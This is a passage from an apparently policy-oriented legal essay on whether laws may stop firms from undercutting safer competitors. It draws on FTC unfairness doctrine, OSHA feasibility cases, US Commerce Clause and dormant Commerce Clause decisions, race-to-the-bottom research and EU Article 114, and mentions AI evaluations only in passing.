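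Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in 2025, has neither endorsed nor rejected the 2022 statement, which formally remains in place. His colleague Mark Meador argued in September 2026 that the FTC should bring more cases under Section 5 alone, but didn't make clear what would count as a violation. As Mondaq also explains, the Supreme Court has allowed the President to dismiss commissioners without cause, so the FTC's interpretation may now follow changes of government more closely.

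The cases the FTC has brought or settled under Ferguson concern a different kind of harm from the one a safety standard is meant to prevent. Mondaq's *The Curtain Rises Again On FTC Act Section 5* describes actions over noncompete agreements, which stop workers from moving to a competitor, and a settlement with Express Scripts, a drug-benefit manager, over its pricing. The FTC began the Express Scripts case in 2024, before Ferguson became chairman. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, reported that a settlement with the pest-control company Rollins had freed more than 18,000 workers from noncompetes. He and Meador judged a noncompete by whether its harm to competition outweighs any benefit to competition that a substantially less restrictive agreement could not achieve.

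That test would be a poor fit for undercutting on safety. A company that releases an untested product early gives buyers another choice, which looks like a benefit to competition, and the test doesn't count the injury to a stranger. The word "exploitative" in the 2022 statement comes closer to what Keppel did. However, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) complains that the criteria are so ambiguous that they raise the cost of compliance and discourage legitimate competition. The Chamber represents businesses that the FTC might sue, but its complaint is especially strong for safety. A company can't easily know in advance whether an agency will later call it unfair to skip a particular safety test, but it can look up the required measures in a statute that names them.

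### Careful employers, laggards and exemptions

In the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write standards that would bind careful and careless employers alike, rather than asking inspectors to decide case by case whether an employer's savings were unfair. OSHA also had evidence of what careful employers did. Stender explains that its first standards, in 1971, included codes that private bodies such as the American National Standards Institute and the National Fire Protection Association had already adopted by consensus. An employer can't easily call a precaution eccentric when its own industry helped write the code that requires it. But established firms can write a code to suit themselves, so consensus is better evidence that a measure is feasible than that it is needed.

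A new standard is hardest on firms that have spent least on safety, and some of them may not survive it. The federal appeals court in Washington considered this problem in *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974). OSHA had limited asbestos in workplace air to five fibres per cubic centimetre and had given employers until 1976 to reach two. Trade unions objected to the delay and to the weight OSHA had given to employers' costs. The judges held that OSHA could consider costs, since Congress had not meant to protect workers by putting their employers out of business. But they did not think a standard had to guarantee every firm's survival. If an employer had lagged behind the rest of its industry in protecting workers and could not afford to catch up, letting it go out of business would be consistent with the purposes of the Occupational Safety and Health Act.

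The judges saw a different problem when only a few leading firms could comply quickly. OSHA might then need to allow more time, so that the standard did not leave those firms in control of the industry. It could also consider whether the industry would lose business to imports or substitute products. Later decisions followed this approach. In 1980 the same court upheld most of OSHA's lead standard, holding that a standard can be feasible even if some marginal firms close, provided it doesn't threaten the industry as a whole. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld OSHA's cotton dust limits for the textile industry, even though OSHA expected some marginal employers to shut down rather than comply.

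The reasoning in Hodgson is persuasive for a factory that could have installed ventilation years ago but kept the money, because the standard ended the advantage that Williams complained about. The argument is less persuasive for a new or small firm that never had the money, since neglect is not why it fell behind, even though its workers are exposed to the same dust.

Congress stated the fairness claim even more directly in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set a federal minimum wage. A Department of Justice brief quotes Congress's finding that substandard labour conditions are an unfair method of competition. In *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a religious charity was exempt from the Act. The foundation ran 38 businesses, including petrol stations, hog farms, a motel and roofing companies. About 300 "associates",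 many of them former addicts or offenders, worked there for food, clothing and shelter but no cash wages.

The associates who testified for the foundation said they were volunteers, and one found the thought of being paid "vexing to my soul". The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless refused the exemption unanimously. The foundation's businesses served the public in competition with ordinary firms, so paying substandard wages would give it an advantage over them, and this was the kind of unfair competition Congress had wanted to prevent. The Court also reasoned that the associates depended on the foundation and expected support in return for their work, and that if workers could opt out by claiming to be volunteers, employers might pressure them to do so.

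The decision shows why exemptions are awkward for any law that rests on the undercutting argument. An exempt company, however admirable its motives, puts the same pressure on its competitors as a company that skips the measure. But the Court limited the rule to ordinary commercial work, which did not include driving the elderly to church or serving a church supper.

Both statutes also protected workers, so neither the asbestos case nor Alamo settles whether a law could stand if all it did was protect one group of firms from another. Nor does Keppel's case, because the limit there concerned the powers Congress had given the FTC rather than the laws a legislature may pass. Judges have answered that question in disputes about licences to sell caskets.

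### Whether protecting sellers is a good enough reason

When a firm challenges a state's economic regulation as unconstitutional, US federal appeals courts normally apply *rational-basis review*, a lenient test that upholds the law if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. These courts are regional, and a ruling by one does not bind the others. They disagree on whether a legitimate aim can include *economic protectionism*, which refers to a law whose only effect or aim is to shield some sellers from competition by others.

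In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that a state cannot restrict a trade merely to protect one group from competition. Nathaniel Craigmiles, a minister, sold caskets in Tennessee for less than funeral homes, which generally marked them up by 250 to 600 per cent. The state ordered him to stop because only licensed funeral directors could sell caskets, and a licence took two years of training. It argued that a poorly made casket might leak and endanger public health, but the judges pointed out that licensed directors were free to sell poorly made caskets too. The court struck down the law because it did nothing about that danger and only protected funeral directors' profits.

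The Fifth Circuit reached the same conclusion in *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013). Benedictine monks in Louisiana made simple wooden caskets and sold them for less than funeral homes charged. To do this legally, the abbey would have had to become a funeral establishment, with a parlour for thirty people, embalming facilities and a full-time funeral director. Yet Louisiana had no rules about how to build a casket and did not require anyone to be buried in one. The Ninth Circuit had also rejected pure protectionism in *Merrifield v. Lockyer* (2008), a case about a California licensing rule for pest controllers.

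The Tenth Circuit took the opposite view in *Powers v. Harris* (2004). Kim Powers wanted to sell caskets over the internet from Oklahoma. The state required her to earn sixty college credits, embalm 25 bodies as an apprentice, and pass examinations, although she had no plans to embalm anyone. The court upheld the law, reasoning that protecting a trade within the state is a legitimate aim unless it violates a specific constitutional provision or federal law. The Second Circuit agreed in *Sensational Smiles v. Mullen* (2015), which concerned a Connecticut rule that only dentists could aim a whitening lamp at a customer's teeth. The court first found enough evidence of a possible health risk to uphold the rule, then added that the wish to favour dentists would also have been enough.

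The judges who accept protectionism argue that legislatures favour particular trades all the time, and do so openly with subsidies and tax breaks. They doubt that courts can separate improper favours from ordinary politics without imposing their own economic views. They also rely on cases such as *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let the city ban most food carts from its French Quarter while exempting two that had been there for years.

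The Fifth Circuit replied that New Orleans had a public purpose in that case, to preserve the character of a historic district that attracted tourists. Almost every law also helps somebody, so if helping the favoured group counts as a legitimate aim by itself, requiring laws to have a legitimate aim rules out very little. One judge in Powers and one in Sensational Smiles voted to uphold the rule but declined to join their colleagues on this point, which suggests that the more permissive position is weaker than a count of courts would imply.

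The Supreme Court declined to hear the Sensational Smiles case in 2016, and later decisions show how rarely the disagreement affects the result. In *Tiwari v. Friedlander* (2022), two men wanted to open a home health agency in Kentucky, where the law required them to show that the area needed one. The Sixth Circuit repeated that protecting existing providers was not a legitimate aim, but it upheld the law because a legislator could have believed that it would control costs or improve care. In *Newell-Davis v. Phillips* (2023), the Fifth Circuit upheld a similar Louisiana law against a social worker who wanted to offer respite care for children with special needs, because the state could reasonably think that it would supervise providers more effectively if there were fewer of them.

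State constitutions can be stricter than the federal one. In 2023 the Georgia Supreme Court struck down a licensing requirement for people paid to help mothers breastfeed, after finding no adequate evidence that unlicensed helpers had harmed anyone. Under Georgia's test, a rule must have a real connection to health or safety, whereas a rule passes the federal test if someone can imagine a reasonable connection.

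The dispute over protectionism hardly matters for a genuine safety standard under rational-basis review. A rule that prevents roof tiles from falling on pedestrians has a legitimate aim in every circuit, even if careful builders lobbied for it and profit from it. The dispute matters if a government can show only that a rule helps compliant firms. The casket cases also suggest that a safety explanation is doubtful if the firms the rule favours can go on causing the harm, as licensed funeral directors could go on selling leaky caskets.

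### Four rivals

A rival that is equally safe at lower cost may take trade from its competitors, but its advantage is not unfair. Suppose a roofer protects her workers and the street with £500 of nets and barriers, which work as well as a £1,400 scaffold. She can bid £900 less than a builder who uses the scaffold, and she puts nobody at greater risk. A law that specifically requires scaffolds would protect her competitors from her, but she could still underbid them under a law that requires any roofer to stop tiles from reaching the street.

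Inspectors can see a scaffold from the pavement, but they would need tests to know whether the nets are as good. It is reasonable to make the roofer prove her claim, because a careless competitor would make the same claim. But if the proof costs £10,000 and she saves £900 on each of ten roofs a year, she needs more than a year to recover the cost. A regulator who wants to exclude inventive newcomers can use the burden of proof to do so without writing a protectionist rule.

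**A rival that skips a useless test.** A builder might pay £300 before every job for a test that has no effect on whether tiles fall. If a competitor drops the test and cuts the price, she loses business because of her own wasted spending, though she may feel that she lost it for being conscientious. A law requiring the test would win back her customers and make them pay for it, much as the casket laws did. American courts have sometimes required safety agencies to provide evidence that a measure would reduce risk. In 1980, a plurality of the Supreme Court held that before cutting the benzene limit from ten parts per million to one, OSHA had to show a significant risk that the lower limit would reduce.

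A useful test can look useless to almost every firm that skips it. Suppose a £100 inspection finds a loose chimney on one roof in 200, and such a chimney would otherwise cause an average of £50,000 of harm. The inspection prevents an average of £250 of harm per job, yet on 199 roofs out of 200 a firm that skips it will seem to have saved money without hurting anyone. A firm's clean record is therefore weak evidence that the inspection is useless. Careful firms' willingness to pay for it is also weak evidence that it is useful, because they may pay out of habit or to reassure clients. When accidents are rare or a technology is new, the government may have to decide whether to require a test without knowing whether it is useful. Many current AI evaluations are in this position, because there is limited evidence on how well they reduce risk.

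**A rival skips a useful test that no law requires.** Now suppose everyone knows that the chimney inspection works, but a competitor skips it. He saves £100 by leaving a stranger with £250 of expected harm. This is the closest of the four cases to Keppel's. The competitor has broken no law, but a careful builder must either lose trade to him or expose people to a danger she has good reason not to create.

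Perhaps the competitor wrongs only the pedestrian, and the builder merely suffers the consequences, like a shopkeeper who loses customers to someone selling stolen goods. Or perhaps he also wrongs the builder by making it expensive for her to act decently, which is closer to the reasoning in Keppel. The choice hardly matters for lawmaking, because her complaint depends on the danger to the pedestrian either way. If the omission affected only informed customers, it would usually be an ordinary budget option and unfair to nobody, as when a roofer openly leaves out a ten-year guarantee.

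The absence of a law does affect how the state should respond. The competitor had no notice that he had to inspect chimneys, so punishing him for past jobs would be harsh. The FTC ordered Keppel to stop, and a new safety standard likewise applies to future work. The standard costs the careful builder little, since she already does the inspection, and it lets her keep inspecting without losing jobs to him.

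Once the inspection is compulsory, the careful builder can also complain that a rival who skips it is breaking the law. The state has required her to spend £100 on every job and has told her that her competitors must do the same. If the state then fails to enforce the rule, she is worse off than with no rule, because she can no longer lawfully match a cheaper bid by skipping the inspection. The other roofing company in Bracknell could have made this complaint about Colwell, whether or not anything ever fell from the roof.

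Louisiana's funeral directors had paid for parlours and embalming rooms, while the monks of an abbey sold caskets without the licence that state law required. The directors were right that a competitor was breaking the rules, but the court struck the rules down as applied to the abbey. A rival's lawbreaking gives compliant firms a good reason to ask for enforcement while a law stands, but it doesn't show that the law should exist. To justify the law, the state has to point to the harm that the required precaution prevents.

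## What American courts require of Congress and of the states

The funeral directors of Tennessee and Louisiana wanted protection from rival casket sellers in their own states. When the cheaper rival is in another state, the outcome in court depends on whether Congress or a state passed the law. Congress may set a national minimum standard so that firms in states with lax rules can't undercut firms in states with strict ones, and it may openly give that as its reason. A state that tries to cancel the same advantage will usually lose in court, and it is more likely to lose if it gives that reason.

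Both results come from the Commerce Clause, the part of the US Constitution that lets Congress regulate trade among the states. Congress can pass only laws that the Constitution authorises, so it has to show that a safety standard falls within this power or another one. States don't need the Constitution's authorisation to pass laws, but judges read the clause as also limiting what states may do to one another's trade.

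### Child labour and wages

In 1916 Congress banned factories from shipping goods to other states if, in the previous thirty days, they had employed children under 14. The ban also applied if children of 14 or 15 had worked more than eight hours a day, more than six days a week, or at night. A father whose two sons worked in a North Carolina cotton mill asked the courts to block the law, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918).

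The government defended the ban with a detailed version of the lax-jurisdiction claim. Mill owners had told state legislatures that they couldn't compete with mills in neighbouring states that used child labour. According to the government, states had repealed good laws and repeatedly put off new ones for this reason alone. Its lawyers doubted that child labour was cheaper, but argued that this didn't matter, because the owners believed it and legislators had given way. They added that a strict state couldn't protect itself, because even if it could keep child-made cloth out of its own shops, its mills would still have to compete with that cloth in other states and at the ports.

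Five of the nine justices rejected the argument. They said that many local laws and conditions give one state an economic advantage over another, and that the Commerce Clause did not give Congress "a general authority to equalize such conditions". Employers in states with minimum wages for women might be at a disadvantage, for example, but the majority thought this obviously did not let Congress shut out goods from states without them. They accepted that Congress could ban the shipment of lottery tickets or impure food, because the harm depended on shipment, but considered cloth made by a child harmless by the time it left the factory.

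The majority reasonably worried about where such a power would end, since nearly every state law affects somebody's costs. But its point about harmless cloth did not answer the government's argument, which was that trade in the cloth harmed child labour laws in other states. That harm did depend on shipping the cloth. Justice Holmes argued in dissent that Congress's power to regulate interstate trade included the power to ban some of it, and that the ban was no less valid because it might influence what states did at home.

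His view became law in *U.S. v. Darby* (1941), when the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overruled the child labour decision. Darby made lumber in Georgia and sold much of it in other states. Prosecutors charged him under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 with paying some workers less than the federal minimum of 25 cents an hour, although Georgia had chosen not to regulate wages. The Court held that Congress could keep such lumber out of interstate trade and could also regulate wages at the sawmill itself. It justified regulating wages with a reason close to the undercutting argument, that competition between goods made under poor conditions and goods made under better ones spread the poor conditions and damaged local businesses.

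The Court added that Congress had in effect condemned this kind of competition as "unfair". The FTC had needed detailed evidence about Keppel's candy boxes before it could call the company's methods unfair, but Congress could make that judgment about wages throughout the economy. The justices did not ask for proof that any state had kept its wage laws weak because of competition from Georgia. They said that the motive and purpose of a regulation of interstate trade were matters for Congress alone.

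### Coal mines in strict and lax states

Surface mining removes the soil and rock above a seam of coal. If the company doesn't put them back, the bare ground can erode, flood the land below and pollute streams. In 1977 Congress passed the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act, which requires companies to restore mined land to roughly its original shape, save and replace the topsoil, and return the best farmland to its earlier productivity. Coal companies challenged the law in two cases, joined by Virginia in one and Indiana in the other. The Supreme Court upheld the law in both cases in 1981.

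In the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act, Congress found that national standards were essential so that competition among coal sellers would not undermine states' ability to "improve and maintain adequate standards". The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this finding in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* and, citing *United States v. Darby*, called preventing such destructive competition "a traditional role" for Congress. In *Hodel v. Indiana*, the Court described the goal as protecting mine operators in strict states from "disadvantageous competition" with operators in states with less rigorous rules.

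The first description is the lax-jurisdiction claim, since it concerns what states can enact. The second is closer to the fairness claim, because companies are the ones who benefit. The Court treated the two as interchangeable and called both goals legitimate. But the same laws also protected farmland, water and public safety, so neither case shows that Congress could protect compliant firms if the precaution benefited no one else.

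Under the two-part test in the Indiana opinion, a court may strike down a law passed under the Commerce Clause only if it is clear that Congress had no rational basis for finding that the regulated activity affects interstate commerce, or that the law's methods have no reasonable connection to its goals. The standard of proof is about as low as in the casket cases, but here judges first ask whether Congress has authority over the subject.

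The trial judge in Indiana had thought that surface mining on prime farmland had only a trivial effect on interstate trade, because it disturbed about 21,800 acres a year, or 0.006 per cent of the national total. The Supreme Court replied that the amount of trade affected was the wrong thing to measure. It also doubted that the effect was trivial, since the disturbed land would have grown about 0.04 per cent of the country's corn, worth about $5 million.

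Congress had plenty of evidence that mining damaged land. Committees began hearings in 1968, and President Ford vetoed two earlier bills before President Carter signed the Act. The Army Corps of Engineers told Congress that mining had disturbed more than 4.4 million acres, of which 1.9 million remained unrestored. The area disturbed each year had grown from 153,000 acres in 1964 to 207,000 in 1974. Witnesses from Illinois and Indiana asked for special protection for farmland, and soil experts testified that companies could restore it if they followed the bill's rules.

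The two opinions describe much less evidence about competition. The committees had reported that existing state laws were inadequate and that the country needed uniform minimum standards, and the Act contained its own finding about competition. But neither opinion identifies a state that had weakened its mining law to keep its coal cheap. This did not matter under the test, because the damage alone was enough to connect mining with interstate trade. A government relying on the undercutting argument alone would get less help from these cases than their language suggests.

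The law's methods were easier to defend. A company that must submit a restoration plan before it digs is more likely to be able to restore the land, and a ban on mining close to schools and houses protects the people in them. The Court did not require every provision to affect trade by itself, as long as each was part of a scheme that did.

The standard also did not have to cost every state the same. The trial court found that 95 per cent of Virginia's surface-minable coal lay under steep slopes, and restoring a mountainside there could cost more than the coal was worth. Justice Powell thought parts of the law unrealistic for Virginia, but he agreed that Congress had the power to pass it. A uniform rule can therefore remove one advantage and create another, since it favours places where compliance is cheap, and a company mining flat land may gain customers from a careful company on a mountain.

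Congress also has to regulate firms directly rather than order states to do it. Virginia complained that the Act took over its power to control the use of land. The Court answered that the Act regulated mining companies, and that a state could choose either to run its own programme to federal standards or to leave the work to federal officials. In 1992 and 1997 the Court held explicitly that Congress may not order a state to pass a law or make state officials enforce a federal one. So if Georgia won't regulate its firms, Congress can regulate them itself but can't order the state's legislature to act.

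The Environmental Law Reporter's *High Court Pens Sweeping Endorsement of Surface Mining Law* (1981) described the Supreme Court's approval of the Act as about as resounding as could be imagined. It also reported that the new Interior Secretary was proposing major staff cuts at the office that enforced the Act. The ruling upheld the standard, but careful mining companies still needed inspectors to check that their competitors met it.

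### The limits that came later

Justice Rehnquist agreed with the result in both mining cases but objected to the wording of the test. The Court sometimes asked only whether an activity affected interstate trade. He thought the effect had to be substantial, because every activity affects trade a little and Congress could otherwise regulate anything.

As Chief Justice, Rehnquist wrote the majority opinion that adopted this position in *United States v. Lopez* (1995). Congress had made it a federal crime to have a gun near a school. The government argued that guns in schools lead to violence and worse education, which eventually harm the economy. The Court struck down the law, the first time since the 1930s that it had found a federal law regulating private conduct to be beyond the commerce power.

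The D.C. Circuit's *Rancho Viejo, LLC v. Norton* (2003) draws four considerations from that decision. Judges ask whether the regulated activity is economic, whether the law applies only to cases with an explicit link to interstate trade, whether Congress made findings about the activity's effect on that trade, and whether the connection between the two is too remote. Neither an explicit link nor findings are required, but findings help when the effect isn't obvious.

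In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court showed that congressional findings can also be insufficient. Congress had let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court, and had collected extensive evidence of what such violence costs the economy. The Court struck down this provision because the violence was not economic activity and because the same reasoning would let Congress regulate almost any crime.

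These decisions would be little obstacle to a safety standard for businesses. Mining coal and repairing roofs for money are economic activities, and their effects on trade don't depend on a long chain of guesses. In 2012 a majority of the justices added that Congress can't use this power to make people who are outside a market buy something in it. A roofer who fails to put up a scaffold couldn't rely on that limit, even though his offence is an omission, because he is already in business and the law regulates how he works.

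Courts have also continued to accept the argument about competition between states, although they have rarely rested a decision on it. *National Ass'n of Home Builders v. Babbitt* (1997) concerned the Delhi Sands Flower-Loving Fly, an insect found in only two California counties. San Bernardino County planned to build a hospital on land where the fly lived, and federal officials warned that altering a nearby road junction would probably kill some of the flies, which would violate the Endangered Species Act. The county and its allies argued that Congress had no power over an insect that never left California.

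Judge Wald, of the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the law partly because of destructive competition between states. A state that protected rare species strictly might lose building projects to a state that didn't, so each had a reason to keep its protection weak. She compared this with Darby's lumber and the coal mines. Judge Sentelle, dissenting, objected that such reasoning had no limit. Wald answered that it covered only harm caused by competition between states, such as the loss of habitat when they lower their standards to attract projects.

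Her limit isn't very tight, because states compete for business through taxes, schools, roads and much else. It was also only her own position. *The Commerce Clause Meets the Delhi Sands Flower-Loving Fly* says the case divided the court three ways on the meaning of the clause. Judge Henderson, who cast the vote that made the majority, relied on the value of biodiversity and on the federal interest in commercial development.

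The same court later heard Rancho Viejo's case, about an endangered toad and a planned development of 280 homes. It upheld the law because building homes for sale is plainly commercial. In a footnote, it added that federal protection also removes states' incentive to lower their standards to attract development. A federal standard is therefore legally safest if it regulates a firm's commercial activity directly and uses competition between states as a supporting reason.

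### Whether states really do lower their standards

A court applying the two-part test doesn't have to decide whether states race to the bottom. A legislator should still want to know, because a national standard takes choices away from the states and may be a mistake if they were choosing well.

Suppose two states sell coal to the same customers. In each state, restoring mined land would cost $10 million a year and save residents $15 million in flood damage and ruined farmland, so each state gains $5 million if both require it. But a state that requires it alone also loses $8 million in wages, profits and taxes to the other, which leaves it $3 million worse off than if neither had acted. If its neighbour already requires restoration, a state gains $5 million by doing the same and $8 million by staying lax. Each state therefore stays lax whatever the other does, and both miss out on the $5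 million gain.

In this example, both governments know the facts and care only about their own residents, yet both would be better off if Congress took the choice away. This is true even if no politician is corrupt and no pollution crosses a border. Judge Wald gave a similar explanation for the federal laws on wages and endangered species. A better standard was a net loss for each state acting alone but a net benefit for all of them together.

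In *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992), the law professor Richard Revesz argued that this account is incomplete and asked why competition between states for companies should be harmful when competition between companies for customers is usually good. He relied partly on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which many states compete for investment and none is large enough to affect the return investors can get elsewhere. In the model, residents of each state weigh cleaner surroundings against the wages they would give up and reach an efficient balance without a federal rule.

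In the coal example, this amounts to denying the $8 million. If miners can soon find equally good work and the mine paid little more in tax than it used in public services, its departure costs the state almost nothing beyond the $10 million already counted. A state that acts alone then keeps nearly all of its $5 million gain, so it has no reason to wait for its neighbour. The states here race only if losing the business would cost a state more than $5 million. If they don't race, a lax state may simply have residents who care more about wages than about the landscape.

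Revesz also argued that a federal standard may shift the competition between states to other policies. A state that can no longer attract mines with weak restoration rules can still offer them lower taxes or fewer safety inspections. To end all such competition, Congress would have to control nearly everything states do, a prospect that had also worried the majority in the child labour case.

This second objection is less damaging for a standard that protects third parties. A state that loses a mine after cutting its taxes has less money for schools, which is a real harm, but the loss doesn't flood people living downhill. Moving the competition from safety to taxes may therefore still be an improvement. Revesz also accepted that Congress may need to act when one state's pollution harms people in another. That justification doesn't depend on a race between states, because a state has too little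 reason to prevent damage across its border even if it has no competitors.

Kirsten Engel, another law professor, replied in *State Environmental Standard-Setting* (1997) that real states don't meet the conditions of the model. A large employer can bargain with several states at once, and officials may care more about a visible new factory than about slow damage to health. Many of the people she surveyed who were involved in state environmental policy reported that fear of losing industry had influenced their state's decisions, although most research at the time suggested that environmental rules had little effect on where companies built plants. If both findings were right, states were giving up environmental protection without attracting or keeping much industry.

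The government had suggested the same thing in 1918, when it said that mill owners' belief that child labour was cheap was influencing legislatures, even though the belief was probably wrong. Engel's survey is better evidence than a lawyer's brief, but it records what people said about decisions and didn't measure the standards. Officials who disliked a weak rule may have blamed competition because it was convenient.

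Later research found that companies respond to strict rules more than Engel's sources had suggested. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002), the economist Michael Greenstone compared American counties that failed federal air-quality standards, and so faced tougher regulation, with counties that met them. Between 1972 and 1987, the counties with tougher rules lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries, relative to the others. Some of this activity moved to the other counties, so the figures overstate the national loss, but they show that a place with strict rules can lose a lot of business.

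Studies of how states react to one another give less support to the idea of a race to the bottom. The economists Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet (2002) examined what industry in each state spent on controlling pollution between 1977 and 1994. States did respond to their neighbours, but they tended to become stricter when already strict neighbours did, and lax neighbours influenced them less. The political scientist David Konisky studied how states enforced federal air, water and waste laws between 1985 and 2000. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), he found that states followed their economic competitors towards both stricter and weaker enforcement, whereas in a race to the bottom they would have followed them mainly towards weaker enforcement.

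All of these states were already subject to federal minimum standards, so the studies can't show how far protection would have fallen without those standards. But they do make it hard to assume that states left to themselves will always weaken protection. Congress may still legislate on that assumption, because mixed evidence is enough under the two-part test.

### Why a state can't cancel a rival's lower costs

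The *dormant Commerce Clause*, a rule that the Constitution does not state explicitly, bars states from discriminating against trade from other states or burdening it unduly, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. The usual explanation is that outside sellers have no vote in the state regulating them. If each state could protect its own producers, the country would soon have fifty sets of trade barriers.

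During the Depression, New York set a minimum price that milk dealers had to pay farmers. Dealers could avoid it by buying in Vermont, where farmers accepted less. New York therefore banned the sale of milk from other states unless the dealer had paid the farmers there at least the New York minimum. The rule treated Vermont's farmers the same as New York's, and it was meant to stop dealers who bought elsewhere from undercutting those who paid the legal price at home.

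The Supreme Court unanimously struck down New York's ban in *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935). Justice Cardozo wrote that the ban obstructed trade as effectively as a customs duty equal to the difference in price. It took away the whole benefit Vermont's farmers got from being able to sell at a lower price. New York argued that farmers who earn a decent living produce cleaner milk, but Cardozo pointed out that the state could set cleanliness standards directly. He thought little free trade between states would remain if a state could exclude goods whenever low prices threatened its farmers or workers.

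Massachusetts tried a less direct method in the 1990s. It imposed a charge on all milk that dealers sold in the state, wherever it was produced, and divided the money among Massachusetts dairy farmers. About two-thirds of the money came from sales of milk produced in other states. In *West Lynn Creamery v. Healy* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the charge and the payments together worked like a tariff. The program's admitted purpose was to help higher-cost farmers compete with lower-cost ones.

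The Court distinguished this scheme from an ordinary subsidy. A state that pays its producers out of general taxation normally doesn't violate the rule, because outside sellers aren't financing their own competitors. A state could therefore probably reimburse its factories for the machine guards it requires, as long as it didn't raise the money from a charge on goods that mostly come from other states. That would relieve compliant firms of the cost without changing their rivals' prices, although taxpayers would pay for it and workers in other states would be no safer.

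Courts can strike down a rule that favours local firms for no good reason, even if it is called a safety measure. Madison, Wisconsin, allowed shops to sell pasteurised milk only if an approved plant within five miles of the city centre had processed it. The city said this made inspection easier. In *Dean Milk Co. v. Madison* (1951), the Supreme Court struck the rule down because the city could have sent inspectors to more distant plants and charged the plants for the visits.

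A rule can also discriminate without mentioning where a product comes from. North Carolina banned crates of apples from carrying any grade except the federal one. Washington State had its own grading system, which was at least as strict and which buyers trusted, so its growers had to repack or relabel their apples while local growers didn't have to change anything. In *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), the Supreme Court rejected North Carolina's claim that it was preventing confusion. The rule took away an advantage that Washington's growers had earned through careful inspection.

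### Conditions on what people sell in the state

A state may still decide what people can sell to its residents. In 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale there of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in pens too small to turn around in. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Pork producers said the law would raise their costs by about 9 per cent and force farmers in Iowa and elsewhere to rebuild their barns.

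The Supreme Court let the law stand in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The producers admitted that it treated Californian and outside farmers alike, but they argued, relying partly on the case about New York's milk, that a state may not pass laws that in practice control how people do business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected any such general rule. The majority explained that New York's law had failed because it deprived outside farmers of a competitive advantage in order to protect local ones, and California had no such aim. Companies that choose to sell in a state normally have to obey its laws.

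The producers' other argument came closer to succeeding. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts may strike down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Four justices thought the producers had described a substantial burden and should have a chance to prove their case. Justice Barrett agreed about the burden but cast the fifth vote to uphold the law, because she thought no court could weigh money against a moral objection to cruelty. Judges may find it easier to weigh a safety rule, since they can compare its costs with the injuries it prevents. That comparison would help a state with good evidence of those injuries but might not help one that had only guessed at them.

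The hardest cases fall between New York's milk law and California's pork law. A state might make its own farmers adopt an expensive method, find that outside farmers are undercutting them, and then ban the sale of food produced any other way. The ban applies equally to all producers, but it also removes the outsiders' cost advantage. California did something like this with eggs. In 2008, voters required larger cages for hens kept in the state, and two years later the legislature applied similar conditions to all eggs sold there. A committee report on the second law described its purpose as levelling the playing field for Californian producers. Six other states sued, but federal courts dismissed the case because the states weren't the right parties to bring it, so the courts never decided whether the stated purpose made the law invalid.

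California's lawyers would have had an easier case without that sentence in the committee report, although it only repeated the reason Congress had written into its coal law. Congress can give this reason because its standard binds firms in every state, and every state has members who vote on it. California's legislature answers to California's egg farmers but not to Iowa's. Congress can also lift the restriction on states, since the Supreme Court has long allowed it to authorise state laws that would otherwise be unconstitutional because they discriminate against out-of-state trade.

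Even a valid state law solves only part of the problem. California's rule covers only pork sold in California, so a farmer who pays for larger pens can still be undercut by cheaper pork in Nevada. In 1918 the federal government made the same point about cloth made by children, and it remains the best practical reason to prefer a federal standard when firms compete nationwide.

A member of Congress who wants to stop firms from undercutting safer competitors can therefore say so in the bill. The standard should bind businesses rather than state legislatures, require measures that are sensibly connected to the danger, and rest on a record of how the industry affects trade between states. A state legislator should justify the bill by a danger the state is entitled to prevent, without mentioning competitors, and apply the same requirement to everything sold or done in the state, wherever the seller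 comes from. The legislator can check the draft by imagining that the state has no producers of its own. California would still have had a reason to regulate pork, but Massachusetts would have had no farmers to receive the money it collected on milk sales.

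## What European courts and trade panels require as proof

The US Supreme Court upheld the coal-mining law under a test about as lenient as rational-basis review, without asking how much business strict states were losing to lax ones. European courts and trade panels have often been more demanding, asking where the careless firm's advantage comes from and whether it is large enough to matter.

### Article 114 and the size of the distortion

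Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the EU its main power to replace differing national rules with common ones. A law passed under it must serve the internal market, the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. The European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can pass such a law, so a government that votes against it may still have to obey it. The EU's AI Act is based mainly on Article 114. The article does not cover employees' rights and interests, so the 1989 directive on workplace safety needed a different legal basis.

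A law can serve the internal market by removing an obstacle to trade, such as a national ban on a product that is legal in another member state. It can also remove a distortion of competition, which arises when firms in one state have lower costs because its rules are laxer. This second reason resembles the undercutting argument, but it covers only advantages created by differences between national laws. If no member state required scaffolds, roofers who used them could lose every job to roofers who didn't, and there would be no distortion of this kind because the law would treat them all alike.

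The EU's Court of Justice accepted that unequal compliance costs can distort competition in *Titanium Dioxide* (C-300/89), decided in 1991. In 1989 the member states' governments had adopted a directive to reduce pollution from the production of titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint. They used the treaty's environmental powers, but the European Commission argued that they should have used what is now Article 114, which gave Parliament a larger role. The Court agreed and annulled the directive, so the governments had to pass the rules again under that article. Without asking how many sales any factory had lost, the Court reasoned that environmental rules burden the factories that must follow them, and that competition could be appreciably distorted if the burden differed from state to state.

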